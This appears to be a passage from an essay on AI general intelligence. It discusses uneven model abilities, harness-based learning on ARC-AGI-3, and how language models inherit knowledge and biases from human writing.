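People who are good at calculus can nearly always do simple sums, but AI models do not reliably follow such human patterns. LeCun told Manyika that a language model can appear "amazingly smart" and then not know something very basic. He blames the way companies train the models. Experts write answers to common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite, and many of the rarer ones resemble nothing in the training data. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, is more positive.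 The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that he thinks today's models are strong at mathematics and programming and reason more and more generally, but still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. He also said that seven years ago he would probably have called them AGI.

Astra's results suggest that part of this gap is closing, since ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn from its own actions. But the learning takes place in the notes and reasoning that the harness keeps. The network's weights do not change while it plays, so without that record the model would have to relearn the game from the beginning.

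Uneven abilities do not show that a system lacks general intelligence. People are uneven too, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue when they ask whether even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human chess player, is really any good at chess. A system that can do most of what people can do, but fails in places where people would not, is still broadly competent, with different strengths and weaknesses from ours. In practice, this makes human exams a poor guide to what it can do. A person who passes a medical exam probably knows many things the exam does not cover, but nobody can safely assume the same of a machine.

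### Breadth learned from human writing

General-purpose models are in one way strong evidence against the view that a broad mind needs hundreds of innate programs. Their designers built a network with few assumptions about any subject, instead of writing separate programs for law, cooking and chemistry. They trained it to predict text, then trained it further on expert answers, human ratings, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. The network learned most of its skills in each subject from the data.

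But people wrote the text, so it already divides the world into objects, causes and people with intentions, and it concentrates on what people find important. Tooby and Cosmides's objection that somebody had to acquire such knowledge first is much stronger against a language model than against a Stone Age child. If humans could write the text only because they were born with core knowledge and hundreds of specialised programs, then the model has received the results of that innate structure second-hand.

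The source of a machine's knowledge doesn't matter to the question of whether a general machine is possible, since children learn from other people too. But a language model provides almost no evidence about how little a mind could start with if it had no teachers.

The same problem affects claims about human biases. If a model trained on human writing makes a typical human error, such as overrating dangers that are often in the news, it may have copied the error from the text. That would not show that intelligent systems have to make such mistakes. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and treat human errors as an opportunity, because engineers can build AI systems for tasks where human judgement is unreliable, such as complicated statistics.

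A cleaner test would require a machine that became competent at a wide range of real-world tasks without learning from anything people had written or done. So far, no machine has met both conditions. MuZero learned without human examples but had to train separately for each game, while the models that can handle a wide range of tasks have all learned from human writing.
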